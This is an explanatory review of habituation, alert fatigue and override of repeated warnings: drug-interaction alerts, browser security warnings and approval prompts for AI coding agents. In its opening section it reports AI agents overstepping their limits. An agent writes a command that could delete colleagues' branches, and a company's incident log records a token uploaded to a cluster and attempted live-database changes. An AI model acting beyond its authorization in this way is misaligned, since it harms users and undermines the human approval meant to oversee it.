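# Habituation to repeated warnings: drug alerts, security prompts and the approval of AI agent actions

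## What habituation is, and four other reasons people dismiss warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. People who move in beside a railway line, for example, soon stop noticing the trains. Doctors, security researchers and software designers use the word, often loosely, to explain why people who see many warnings come to dismiss most of them, including some that matter. People also dismiss warnings because they have too many to deal with, because earlier ones were wrong, because they click before they think, or because they have read the warning and disagree with it. All five causes look the same to an observer, but they call for different remedies, and a designer who guesses the wrong cause can make things worse.

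### Three kinds of prompt

A doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin enough to cause bleeding, so the ordering software shows a drug-interaction alert. The alert is interruptive, meaning that the doctor cannot continue until she responds. She can cancel the order or override the alert, which means going ahead despite it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied a network of clinics in and around New York, where the median clinician received nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, in addition to more than 4,000 reminders about such things as vaccines and screening.

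Most overrides do no harm, but clinicians override so many alerts that the total harm is large. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that clinicians in the United States dismissed 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harm in 2014. By that estimate, 5.5 million of the dismissals (roughly one in ten) were inappropriate, and these led to about 196,600 adverse drug events, or one for every 28 inappropriate dismissals.

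The second prompt appears at home, when someone opens a bank's website and the browser shows a warning that it cannot verify the site's identity. The cause is usually a badly configured server, but occasionally the site is an impostor, and the person who clicks through hands over a password. Adherence means doing what a warning advises, which here is leaving the page. Phones show a similar but milder warning when a new app asks to read the owner's contacts or location. An owner who taps "Allow" to get on with things sees no harm, but cannot take the data back afterwards.

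In the newest case, a developer tells an AI coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work on a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and writes a command to delete those that look old. Before running it, the agent shows an approval request, which asks a person to allow the action. The developer may have meant only the branches on his own laptop. If he approves the request without reading it, his colleagues' work may be deleted too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of its own agents' mistakes, which also records an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live database. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command. Anthropic's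 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automatic check became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, though developers can still choose to approve actions by hand.

Approval requests differ from older warnings in what triggers them. A drug alert appears when software matches an order to a known danger, while an approval request appears because the action belongs to a broad type, such as shell commands, whether or not the particular command is risky. The doctor also knows what she ordered, whereas the developer has to work out what a command written by software will do. A false alarm is a warning shown when no danger calls for a different action. A request to approve a harmless command isn't strictly a false alarm, because it doesn't warn of danger, but the experience is probably much the same for the developer who has to stop and answer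 it.

### What psychologists mean by habituation

When a bell rings near a cat, the cat turns its head. If the bell keeps ringing, the turns become smaller and rarer. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn again at the next ring. The encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* uses this example to explain why tired ears or muscles cannot account for the decline. Seeing a mouse does not rest the cat's ears or muscles, and recordings from the first relay of its auditory system show that the sound still arrives at full strength.

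Richard Thompson and William Spencer drew up the classic list of habituation's characteristics in 1966. In 1970 Philip Groves and Thompson added a theory in which habituation, which lowers the response, competes with sensitization, a general state of arousal that temporarily raises it. The current version of the list comes from a group of researchers who met in August 2007 to revise it. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) reports that they changed little of substance and added a tenth characteristic, on long-term effects. Their definition, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, is "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation" and that does not come from sensory or muscle fatigue. Clinicians use the looser term "alert fatigue" for dismissing alerts because there are too many of them or because too few are relevant. The name is unfortunate,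 since the definition of habituation excludes literal fatigue.

The decline is steepest at the start. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a teaching handout based on the 1966 paper, describes it as usually a negative exponential function of the number of presentations. One can write this as

R(n) = R∞ + (R₁ − R∞) · e^(−k(n−1))

where R₁ is the response to the first showing, R(n) the response to the nth, R∞ the level at which the response settles, and k the speed of the decline. If k is large, a few showings do most of the damage. That seems to be the case for security warnings, where studies that measured attention directly found it falling after two or three exposures, according to Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*.

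The response recovers at least partly when the stimulus is withheld, but each round of repetition and rest tends to make the next decline faster or deeper. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) lists all ten characteristics of habituation, and some of the less well-known ones suggest that a break may not solve the problem. Continued exposure after the response has reached its floor can delay later recovery, so showing a warning to someone who already ignores it can still do harm. Some patterns of repetition have effects that last for days or weeks. More frequent stimulation speeds up both the decline and the recovery. The response declines faster for weak stimuli, presumably including a grey dialog box, than for strong ones, and it may not decline at all for very intense ones.

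Habituation is partly specific to the stimulus that caused it. But *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists criteria for habituation, one of which is that it transfers to other stimuli that share elements with the original. This could matter a good deal on a computer, where most dialogs share a frame, a typeface and an "OK" button. Someone might habituate to security warnings largely by dismissing software update notices.

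Novelty can restore the response in two easily confused ways. One is to change the stimulus itself, as designers do with polymorphic warnings, whose look changes from one showing to the next while the message stays the same. The other is dishabituation, in which a separate new event, such as the mouse, restores the response to the old, unchanged stimulus. Dishabituation weakens with repetition, so a second and third mouse would restore less of the response than the first. Any novelty that a designer uses every day would probably weaken in a similar way.

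*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the setting in which it developed. Textbooks therefore simplify when they class it as non-associative learning, in which the response changes without the animal linking the stimulus to anything else. If habituation to warnings is also tied to the setting, a doctor who has stopped noticing an alert on one hospital's system might notice it again on another's.

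In most of this research, the response that habituates is a reflex or a movement of attention. Hospital and browser logs record clicks, which come several steps later, so they don't measure habituation directly. Asking people doesn't help much either, because habituation happens involuntarily and without awareness (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*). Kirwan and colleagues note that security researchers have often inferred habituation from low adherence without measuring it, but low adherence has other possible causes.

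### Overload, learned distrust, habit and considered override

Warning researchers use a model called C-HIP (communication–human information processing), which follows a warning from the moment someone notices it to what they finally do. Vance and colleagues place habituation at the attention stage and habit at the other end, at behaviour. The other three causes fit roughly in between. Overload limits what a person can take in, distrust affects what they believe, and a considered override is a decision.

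Overload means that more information arrives than a person has the time or mental capacity to sort. Ancker and colleagues contrast it with what they call desensitization, which is close to habituation. If clinicians are becoming desensitized, they should accept a new alert most often in its first months and less often after that. If they are overloaded, they should accept alerts less often as their patients become more complicated and uninformative alerts pile up, regardless of how long an alert has been in use. Overload should also come and go. Intensive care nurses interviewed in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) describe it as a balance that shifts with the patients, the staffing and the nurse's own condition.

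Learned distrust develops when people find out, consciously or not, that an alarm is unreliable, and so respond to it less. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may follow a pattern known as probability matching, in which people's response rate roughly matches the share of alarms that are real. If one alarm in ten is real, they act on about one in ten. Distrust is hard to separate from habituation in practice, because each false alarm both repeats the warning and adds to the evidence that it is unreliable. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as filtering out stimuli that have not led to relevant outcomes, which sounds much like distrust. The best way to separate the two is to show two groups the same number of warnings and vary only the share that are true. If habituation were the only cause, both groups would respond at the same rate.

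A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers automatically, such as clicking "OK" when a dialog appears. Unlike habituation it needs a reward, though a small one will do: the box goes away and work resumes. Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, argue that override becomes habitual under alert overload. They object to the common practice of treating the override rate as a measure of how good alerts are, because that assumes people read the alerts and found them irrelevant. Wang, Goh and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. Habit strength H starts at zero, and after each alert it moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert, or towards 0 if she acted on it:

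H(t+1) = H(t) + α · (a(t) − H(t))

Here a(t) is 1 for a dismissal and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.05, one of the values tested, twenty dismissals in a row raise habit strength to about 0.64. One conscientious response then lowers it only to 0.61, which suggests why such habits might be hard to break.

The last reason is the considered override, where the person understands the warning and rejects it. Ancker and colleagues accept that many overrides are right because doctors know things that the record does not hold in a form the software can use. People can also dismiss a warning because it comes at a bad time, even when they don't dispute its content. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton and colleagues, 2026), a hospital doctor described opening a patient's chart with "a very specific goal". The doctor understood the alert about updating the patient's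 resuscitation status, but the update was not a priority at that point.

Clinical writing tends to call most of these reasons "fatigue". The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) tried to draw a single definition from the literature, but this was difficult because many publications described the term only loosely or not at all. The descriptions it did find included sensory overload, desensitization and scepticism towards the alarm system. A report of "alarm fatigue" on a ward therefore gives little indication of how to fix it.

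### Some hard cases

Suppose a doctor correctly overrides a drug interaction alert in one second. She has treated the patient for years, has already arranged extra blood tests and recognises the alert from its heading. This is a considered override, and it is quick because she did the thinking before the alert appeared. A colleague clicks just as fast without noticing which alert it is, and his order happens to be safe too. Reviewers reading the two charts would record both as appropriate overrides, meaning overrides that experts looking at the case afterwards judge to have been right, and could not tell them apart. The difference would show if a different and serious interaction appeared in the same box, because she should stop while he carries on. But after a few hundred correct one-second overrides, she too may be clicking without noticing which alert it is.

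The hospital data behind the habit formula raise the same difficulty on a large scale. Wang, Goh and colleagues followed 1,152 doctors at a Singapore hospital campus through 66,049 appearances of one alert, which asked whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 91% of them. They dismissed 13% in under a second, too fast to read anything, and the average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 at the sixtieth. Doctors with a stronger history of dismissal were also more likely to dismiss the next alert. Some of this is surely habit, but the alert also came back every time a doctor opened the chart until somebody answered it properly, more than 30 times for the average patient. A doctor who sees it for the fifth time that day knows what it says and may reasonably be leaving it for later or for someone else. Any lasting reason for dismissing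 an alert will make past dismissals predict future ones. The study controlled for how often each doctor had seen the alert for each patient, which helps, but Wang, Goh and colleagues do not claim to have shown that habit causes dismissal.

Kirwan and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt that users were least likely to heed browser warnings about the most common secure-connection error. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as a sign of warning fatigue. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would distrust if the most common error is also the one that most often turns out to be harmless. The frequency of the error is therefore not enough to distinguish habituation from distrust.

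There are even more possible explanations when people approve an AI agent's dangerous action. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval request showed a plainly dangerous command. The detection rate, here the share of testers who refused the command, was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers may have become less attentive to the prompts, or approving may have become a reflex. They may also have reasonably inferred from fifty harmless requests that the next one would be harmless, or they may have been tired. Clicking "don't ask again" is different because the developer makes one decision, possibly a bad one, about every future prompt of that type.

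### What each cause predicts

The causes also reinforce one another. Overload encourages fast clicking, fast clicking builds habit, and false alarms add repetition and create distrust. A single intervention will therefore rarely isolate one cause. Changing a warning's look is an especially weak test because it should reduce habituation and also disrupt habit by removing the familiar cue. Rest separates those two better, since habituation should partly wear off overnight while a habit should remain, but it does not separate habituation from tiredness. Cutting false alarms usually reduces the total number of warnings too, so a fair test of distrust has to keep the total constant. Requiring a deliberate act, such as typing a reason, should interrupt an automatic click, but someone who has already decided to proceed will type the reason and continue.

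| Cause of dismissal | The warning changes its look | The user rests | False alarms fall | The user must perform a deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention returns, then fades as the new look becomes familiar | Attention partly recovers, and fades faster next time | No change if the total number of warnings stays the same; slower fading if it drops | Helps only if the act depends on the warning's content |
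| Overload | No gain, and possibly a loss, since an unfamiliar layout takes effort | Better until the load returns | Better, mainly because there is less to sort | Worse overall, because the act adds work |
| Learned distrust | Little gain once the user recognises the source | No change | Better, but slowly, as the user meets more true warnings | The user performs the act and goes ahead |
| Habit | The automatic click fails if the cue has changed enough | Little change if the setting is the same | Little change at first, since the click does not depend on the content | A large gain, until the act becomes automatic too |
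| Considered override | No change | No change | Fewer overrides, because more of the warnings are right | Same decision, more time spent |

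## How often clinicians override drug alerts, and whether repetition is the reason

Clinicians override roughly eight or nine out of ten drug-interaction alerts. Many of those overrides are correct, so a high rate does not by itself mean patients are in danger. The evidence that repetition makes clinicians less responsive to alerts is weaker than common talk of "alert fatigue" suggests, and some of it suggests the opposite.

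### Why override rates differ so much

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. They submitted the paper to a journal in November 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared, so the figures may change. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%, with an interval of 85% to 95%.

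The spread among the studies matters more than the ten-point gap between these averages. The 2024 review gives an I² of 100%. I² is the share of the variation between studies that chance cannot explain, so practically all of the variation reflects real differences in hospitals, alerts and methods. The confidence interval describes only how precisely the reviewers know the average, and a particular hospital's rate can lie far outside it. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

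Much of the difference probably comes from what sets off an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined clinics in Boston where a committee had spent years pruning the list of interactions that trigger alerts. Clinicians there overrode 60.2% of interaction alerts. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of a system whose threshold for alerting was too low, in which doctors overrode 89.4% of alerts for interactions the software rated as highly severe.

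Override rates also vary by setting. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of all kinds of drug alerts. In one of them, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, found that residents (doctors in training) overrode 64% and senior staff 56%. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. If time pressure were the main cause, one might expect more overrides for the sickest patients, although doctors may check more carefully when a patient is very sick.

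Studies also differ in how they count overrides. At a hospital in Seoul, alerts appear as a line of text beneath the order and require no answer. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, therefore counted a drug-interaction alert as overridden if the doctor removed neither drug. This count includes doctors who kept both drugs but ordered extra blood tests, as well as doctors who never saw the alert.

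### How many overrides are right

The Boston study shows how reviewers judge whether an override was appropriate, and how much that judgment depends on their method. The clinics' software sorted drug interactions into three levels. For life-threatening interactions, it required the prescriber to stop one of the drugs. For the mildest, it showed a notice that did not interrupt. Slight and colleagues studied the middle level, interactions likely to cause serious injury. For these, the prescriber could either cancel the order or choose a reason from a list to override the alert. These alerts appeared 24,849 times over three years.

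The researchers sampled 496 of the overrides, taking eight at random from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The sample therefore does not represent the clinics as a whole. A panel of doctors and pharmacists compared each drug pair with published evidence and judged 338 of the overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 included overrides of alerts about combining sildenafil (Viagra) with tamsulosin, a prostate drug, which together can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about combining certain antidepressants with migraine drugs. The panel classed such pairs as inappropriate because of their risk, so it may have counted an override as inappropriate even when the doctor had an unusual but sound reason for it.

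Of every 1,000 such alerts in these clinics, clinicians accept 398 and override 602. If the proportion of sampled overrides that were right, 68.2%, holds for all 602, about 411 are right and 191 are wrong. The true number of wrong overrides may well be lower, because the study sampled only clinicians who override nearly everything, and they are probably less selective than their colleagues.

The same calculation gives very different results with other figures from the review by Poly and colleagues. One study in the review, led by Karen Nanji, a co-author of the Boston paper, covers outpatient alerts from the same three years. It reports the same 60.2% override rate for interaction alerts, so it may well draw on the same alerts, yet its reviewers judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate. In an intensive care study, clinicians overrode 91.9% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 82%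 of the overrides appropriate.

| What happens to 1,000 interaction alerts | Accepted | Rightly overridden | Wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston primary care, from Slight and colleagues | 398 | 411 | 191 |
| Nanji's outpatient study, from Poly and colleagues | 398 | 72 | 530 |
| Intensive care, from Poly and colleagues | 81 | 754 | 165 |

The intensive care unit has by far the highest override rate but the fewest wrong overrides, so a manager who used override rates to decide which of these settings needs help would choose the wrong one.

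The gap between the two outpatient rows is harder to accept, since the override rates are identical. It seems to come from teams using different criteria rather than from careless reviewing. Where studies in the review had two people judge the same cases, they agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Sampling may also play a part. Across all the studies in the review, the appropriate share of interaction overrides runs from 0% to 95%, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with the inappropriate share running from 3.2% to more than 90%. Any single figure for the rate of wrong overrides, including the 191 above, therefore deserves little trust outside the place where it was measured.

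Overrides of other types of alert look less troubling. Reviewers judged 63.4% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. This may be why the national estimate for 2014, which was not limited to interactions, put inappropriate dismissals at only about one in ten.

An appropriate override can still leave the patient unprotected if the clinician doesn't follow up. The Boston clinicians' most common reason for overriding was "will monitor as recommended", which meant they would order a follow-up test. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 appropriate overrides with that reason and found the test in only 43 (35.5%). Clinicians who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases (60%). Across all reasons, clinicians carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides (63%). If the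 same rate held across the 1,000 alerts, about 151 of the 411 appropriate overrides would have had no proper follow-up, compared with 191 overrides that were inappropriate.

Some clinicians probably picked whatever reason would close the alert. In 80 of the 496 overrides, they chose "other" and typed nothing beside it, although the charts suggested a possible explanation for most of these. Follow-up didn't improve with experience. Staff physicians carried out the intended action in 47% of their appropriate overrides, nurses in 83%, and medical assistants in all but one of 34. The reasons clinicians give are therefore poor evidence of what they thought or did, which makes it hard to use them to tell a considered override from a reflexive one.

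### Whether overrides harm patients

Few studies have measured what happens to patients after an override. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. Five of the 23 in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug), and all five reported more of them after inappropriate overrides. That suggests that reviewers' judgements about which overrides are inappropriate are related to patient harm, but it doesn't show how often harm follows. For allergy alerts, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study of outcomes, in which overridden alerts seldom led to an adverse event.

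Harm from inappropriate overrides is hard to detect because few alerts lead to it. If one adverse event follows every 28 inappropriate overrides, as in the national estimate, the 191 in the worked example would lead to about seven events. This is a rough figure because it combines data from different settings. Seven events among 1,000 alerts, in patients who are often already ill and taking several drugs, would be easy to miss without a large study and careful chart review.

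Comparing patients whose prescribers see interaction alerts with patients whose prescribers don't is a more direct test of whether the alerts protect anyone. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for such comparisons from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found only eight, seven of them randomized trials, with 43,413 patients in all. Alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.01 to 4.27). Their effect on harmful interactions was uncertain (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34), with a range from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase. Deaths were too rare to compare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without. Current evidence does not rule out a moderate benefit for patients, but Holbrook and colleagues conclude that it shows no major one.

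A broader 2025 review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, had more encouraging results. Of the 69 studies it covered, on prescribing alerts of all kinds, 58 (84%) reported that prescribing improved. Seven of the 11 studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter hospital stay.

This is consistent with the high override rates. If clinicians override 80% of alerts, they still reconsider 200 of every thousand orders that trigger one, and most of those orders might have gone through without the alerts. Some doctors may also learn from an alert and stop prescribing the combination, a benefit that isn't counted as an accepted alert.

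The 84% figure probably overstates how well alerts work, though. It is the share of studies that found any benefit, however small. Most compared prescribing before and after a hospital switched the alerts on, and only 12 of the 56 studies without randomization allowed for seasonal changes. Of those 56, 89% found an improvement, compared with 62% of the 13 randomized trials. Alerts about drug interactions also did worse than most other kinds. Only ten studies could isolate their effect, and five of those found an improvement, compared with nine of eleven studies of alerts based on laboratory results. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American evidence report, found moderate-strength evidence that electronic ordering with such software is associated with fewer medication errors, but low-strength evidence that it prevents adverse drug events. Melissa Baysari, who studies how clinicians use such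 software, is more sceptical. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, she sees limited evidence that alerts change practice or improve patients' outcomes, particularly in hospitals.

### Testing whether repetition is the cause

Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or desensitization, their term for something close to habituation, better explained overrides. From January 2010 to June 2013, the 112 primary care clinicians in their data (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

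To test overload, the researchers compared clinicians' workloads. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the number of reminders per visit and how many illnesses the patients had. They couldn't judge by hand which of well over a million messages were uninformative, so they used the share of repeats as a measure, counting alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

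The amount of work made no measurable difference. The number of reminders did. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower, and for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats it was 10% lower. These are proportional reductions, so they multiply:

A = A₀ × 0.70^r × 0.90^(p/5)

Here A₀ is the acceptance rate of a comparison clinician, r is the number of extra reminders per visit, and p is the extra share of repeats in percentage points. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. An otherwise similar colleague who received one more reminder per visit, and whose share of repeats was ten percentage points higher, would accept about 19.4% × 0.70 × 0.81, or 11%.

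The study compared clinicians with one another and did not add or remove reminders, so it does not show what adding a reminder would do. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because if a reminder returns until somebody deals with it, clinicians who ignore reminders will collect more of them per visit and a higher share of repeats. Clinicians also accepted reminders at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug alert they received per visit, the opposite of what a simple account of overload would predict. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients explains this, such as how many drugs they take. That is plausible, but an unmeasured feature could then explain the other associations too.

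The data on repeated alerts are equally ambiguous. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of a reminder's later appearances for the same patient if they had overridden it the first time, and 51.9% if they had accepted it. Automatic clicking would produce this pattern, but so would a lasting reason to override, such as a patient who refuses the flu vaccine every time the doctor offers it.

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by tracking whether clinicians' acceptance of new reminders fell over time. Six new reminders qualified, having run for at least six months and gone to at least ten clinicians five or more times each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder to vaccinate patients over 65 against flu, and later in the season many patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and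 the remaining three showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of desensitization.

That conclusion is fair, but the test could easily have missed habituation. The researchers averaged responses by month, and a drop as fast as the one measured for security warnings would be over within the first month. The clinicians were also already used to thousands of reminders a year. If habituation carries over between messages that look alike, they would have been habituated to a new reminder in the usual box on its first day, and its acceptance rate would have been flat from the start. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility when they write that heavy exposure may have left little room for either effect to show.

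None of the six was a drug alert, and clinicians in these clinics accepted so few drug alerts that a decline would have been hard to detect. Physicians accepted 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%. A clinician who received 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted 0.3% of them would accept three, and a 30% fall would reduce that to about two. For drug alerts, the associations with repeats and with patients' illnesses were similar in size to those for reminders, but too uncertain to rely on. The study therefore doesn't establish whether repetition had led clinicians to ignore drug alerts or whether the alerts had never been much use. The fourfold difference between the professions suggests that repetition isn't the only reason for the overrides, since both groups used the same software in the same clinics. Nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and may have found the alerts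 more informative.

### Studies that did find a decline

The best evidence that clinicians respond less to alerts over time comes from a study of alerts for clinical trial recruitment, not drug safety. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), Embi and Leonard followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. An alert appeared whenever a physician saw a patient who might suit a particular trial, so that the physician could refer them. Physicians responded to about half of these alerts at first and about 35% at the end.

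The response rate fell by 2.7% per time period, which some later papers misreport. Ancker and colleagues, for example, give the figure as 2.7% per week. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, the period was two weeks, and arithmetic supports this. Starting from 50%, a fall of 2.7% every two weeks gives

50% × 0.973¹⁷ ≈ 31%

in the eighteenth and last period, a little below the observed 35% because the decline levelled off. A fall of 2.7% every week would give 50% × 0.973³⁵ ≈ 19%, far below anything that Embi and Leonard reported. The mistake roughly doubles the speed of the decline.

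This study was better suited to studying habituation than the work on reminders, because the alert was new to the physicians and its response rate started high enough to fall. The decline was gradual, and physicians were still responding to about a third of the alerts after eight months. Habituation could explain the decline, but so could waning interest in the trial or experience of patients who turned out not to qualify. Referring a patient to a study also mainly serves the research, so a busy doctor may skip it for reasons that wouldn't apply to a warning about a dangerous prescription.

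Doctors' compliance with drug alerts also declines somewhat, over longer periods. The hospital in Seoul switched on its quiet, in-line alerts in 2016, and Cha and colleagues followed 993 doctors through 2.7 million alerts over 18 months. The override rate averaged 61.9%. It began to climb more steeply after about a year, and for the average doctor it was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. A habit of clicking automatically cannot explain the increase, because these alerts had no button to click.

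Textbook habituation also fits poorly, because the override rate changed more steeply after a year of daily use than at the beginning. Cha and colleagues suggest that doctors may have needed that long to become familiar with the system and tired of its messages. But the number of alerts also rose after the first year, and the researchers could not rule out a change in the rules that triggered them. If the extra alerts were less relevant, doctors would have had good reason to override a larger share.

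The same doubt applies to longer comparisons. Légat and colleagues cite one study in which overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, and another in which they rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006. In the second study, the earlier sample contained only 105 alerts and the later one 420. Over such long periods, staff, drugs and allergy records all change, and out-of-date allergy records are a well-known source of false alarms. The higher override rates therefore don't establish that any individual clinician became less responsive to alerts.

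Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between how many alerts a hospital has and how often clinicians override them. If repetition alone drove overrides, one might expect hospitals with more alerts to have higher override rates. The review's finding adds only weak evidence against repetition, because hospitals differ in many other ways.

### Overriding as a habit

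The habit account in Baysari and colleagues' *Alert override as a habitual behavior* could explain flat response rates, because the cue for the habit need not be the alert's text. If the cue is the box itself, or the point in the ordering process when a box usually appears, clinicians would habitually override even a new alert that appears in the same form. Acceptance would start low and stay low, much as it did for some of the new reminders in New York.

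Baysari's team based the argument on observing and interviewing doctors, which can reveal things that click records cannot. Wang, Goh and colleagues cite another of Baysari's studies, in which senior doctors read only 17% of the alerts they received, while junior doctors read 78%. Doctors can't reject a warning they haven't read, so most of the senior doctors' overrides were not based on what the alerts said. Some may still have been right, if the doctor had already considered the interaction.

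The Singapore study of catheter alerts tried to test the habit account by calculating the strength of each doctor's habit. When habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on the rate of habit formation used in the formula. The analysis compared each doctor with their own record, so the link wasn't merely due to some doctors dismissing everything. It held at every rank from interns to senior specialists, which does not match the large difference between juniors and seniors in Baysari's study. Wang, Goh and colleagues also report that simpler measures, such as a doctor's past rate of dismissal, gave similar results, so the formula adds little to the observation that past dismissals predict later ones.

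Together, these studies make it likely that some overrides are automatic, and quite possible that habituation contributes. They do not show that clinicians would heed many more drug alerts if each one seemed new. The evidence better supports the suspicion that clinicians receive too many uninformative alerts, including repeats about the same patient. Ancker and colleagues therefore recommend cutting those repeats before trying to make old alerts look new.

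### A proposed measure of alert fatigue

Researchers rarely state what would count as alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians and found only one with an operational definition, meaning an explicit test for whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes that more alerts produce more fatigue when that is the question to be answered. The other reviews reported figures such as alert counts and override rates without explaining how these related to fatigue. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

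The missing definition has practical consequences. Ray and colleagues argue that if clinicians were just worn out, they should override every type of alert at a similar rate. In Nanji's outpatient study, the rates varied widely by type. Interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. This looks more like clinicians underestimating the risk of interactions than general fatigue. If so, the remedy might be to show more clearly how severe each interaction is, whereas cutting alerts could remove some that matter.

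Their proposed measure is a statistically significant and sustained fall in how often clinicians respond appropriately to a set of alerts, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other influences. An appropriate response can be an acceptance or an override, whichever was right for the patient. Requiring the fall to last helps to exclude a bad month or a seasonal rush.

This differs from watching the override rate, as an invented example shows. Two hospitals start with identical figures, and the override rate at both later rises from 83% to 90%.

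| Per 1,000 alerts | Both hospitals at baseline | Hospital A later | Hospital B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that should change the order | 200 | 200 | 110 |
| Of those, alerts that clinicians accept | 150 | 90 | 82 |
| Other alerts, rightly overridden | 780 | 790 | 872 |
| Override rate | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate responses | 93% | 88% | 95% |

In hospital A, clinicians have begun to miss alerts they used to catch, and the measure falls. In hospital B, the software now produces more irrelevant alerts, which clinicians rightly override, and the measure rises slightly. The override rate rises in both hospitals, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

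The example also shows that a clinician could score well without reading the alerts. Most of the alerts are irrelevant, so overriding all of them would still score 80% at baseline. Tracking only the alerts that should change the order would be more revealing. Clinicians in hospital A went from accepting 75% of those to accepting 45%, a drop of 30 points, compared with five in the overall score.

Ray and colleagues describe the proposal as hypothetical, and nobody has yet tested it. It would be expensive because experts would have to review charts month after month, and the disagreements between review teams suggest that they would need to agree on criteria first and then keep them fixed. A fall in the measure would not show what caused it, so Ray and colleagues suggest checking whether such falls go together with separate measures of overload, desensitization and distrust. Setting a baseline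 may be the hardest part, because researchers would have to start counting when an alert or a clinician is new. In clinics like those in New York, where clinicians were already overriding more than 99% of drug alerts, the rate of appropriate responses has almost no room to fall, so the measure would probably detect no fatigue.

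## Brain imaging, eye tracking and warnings that change their look

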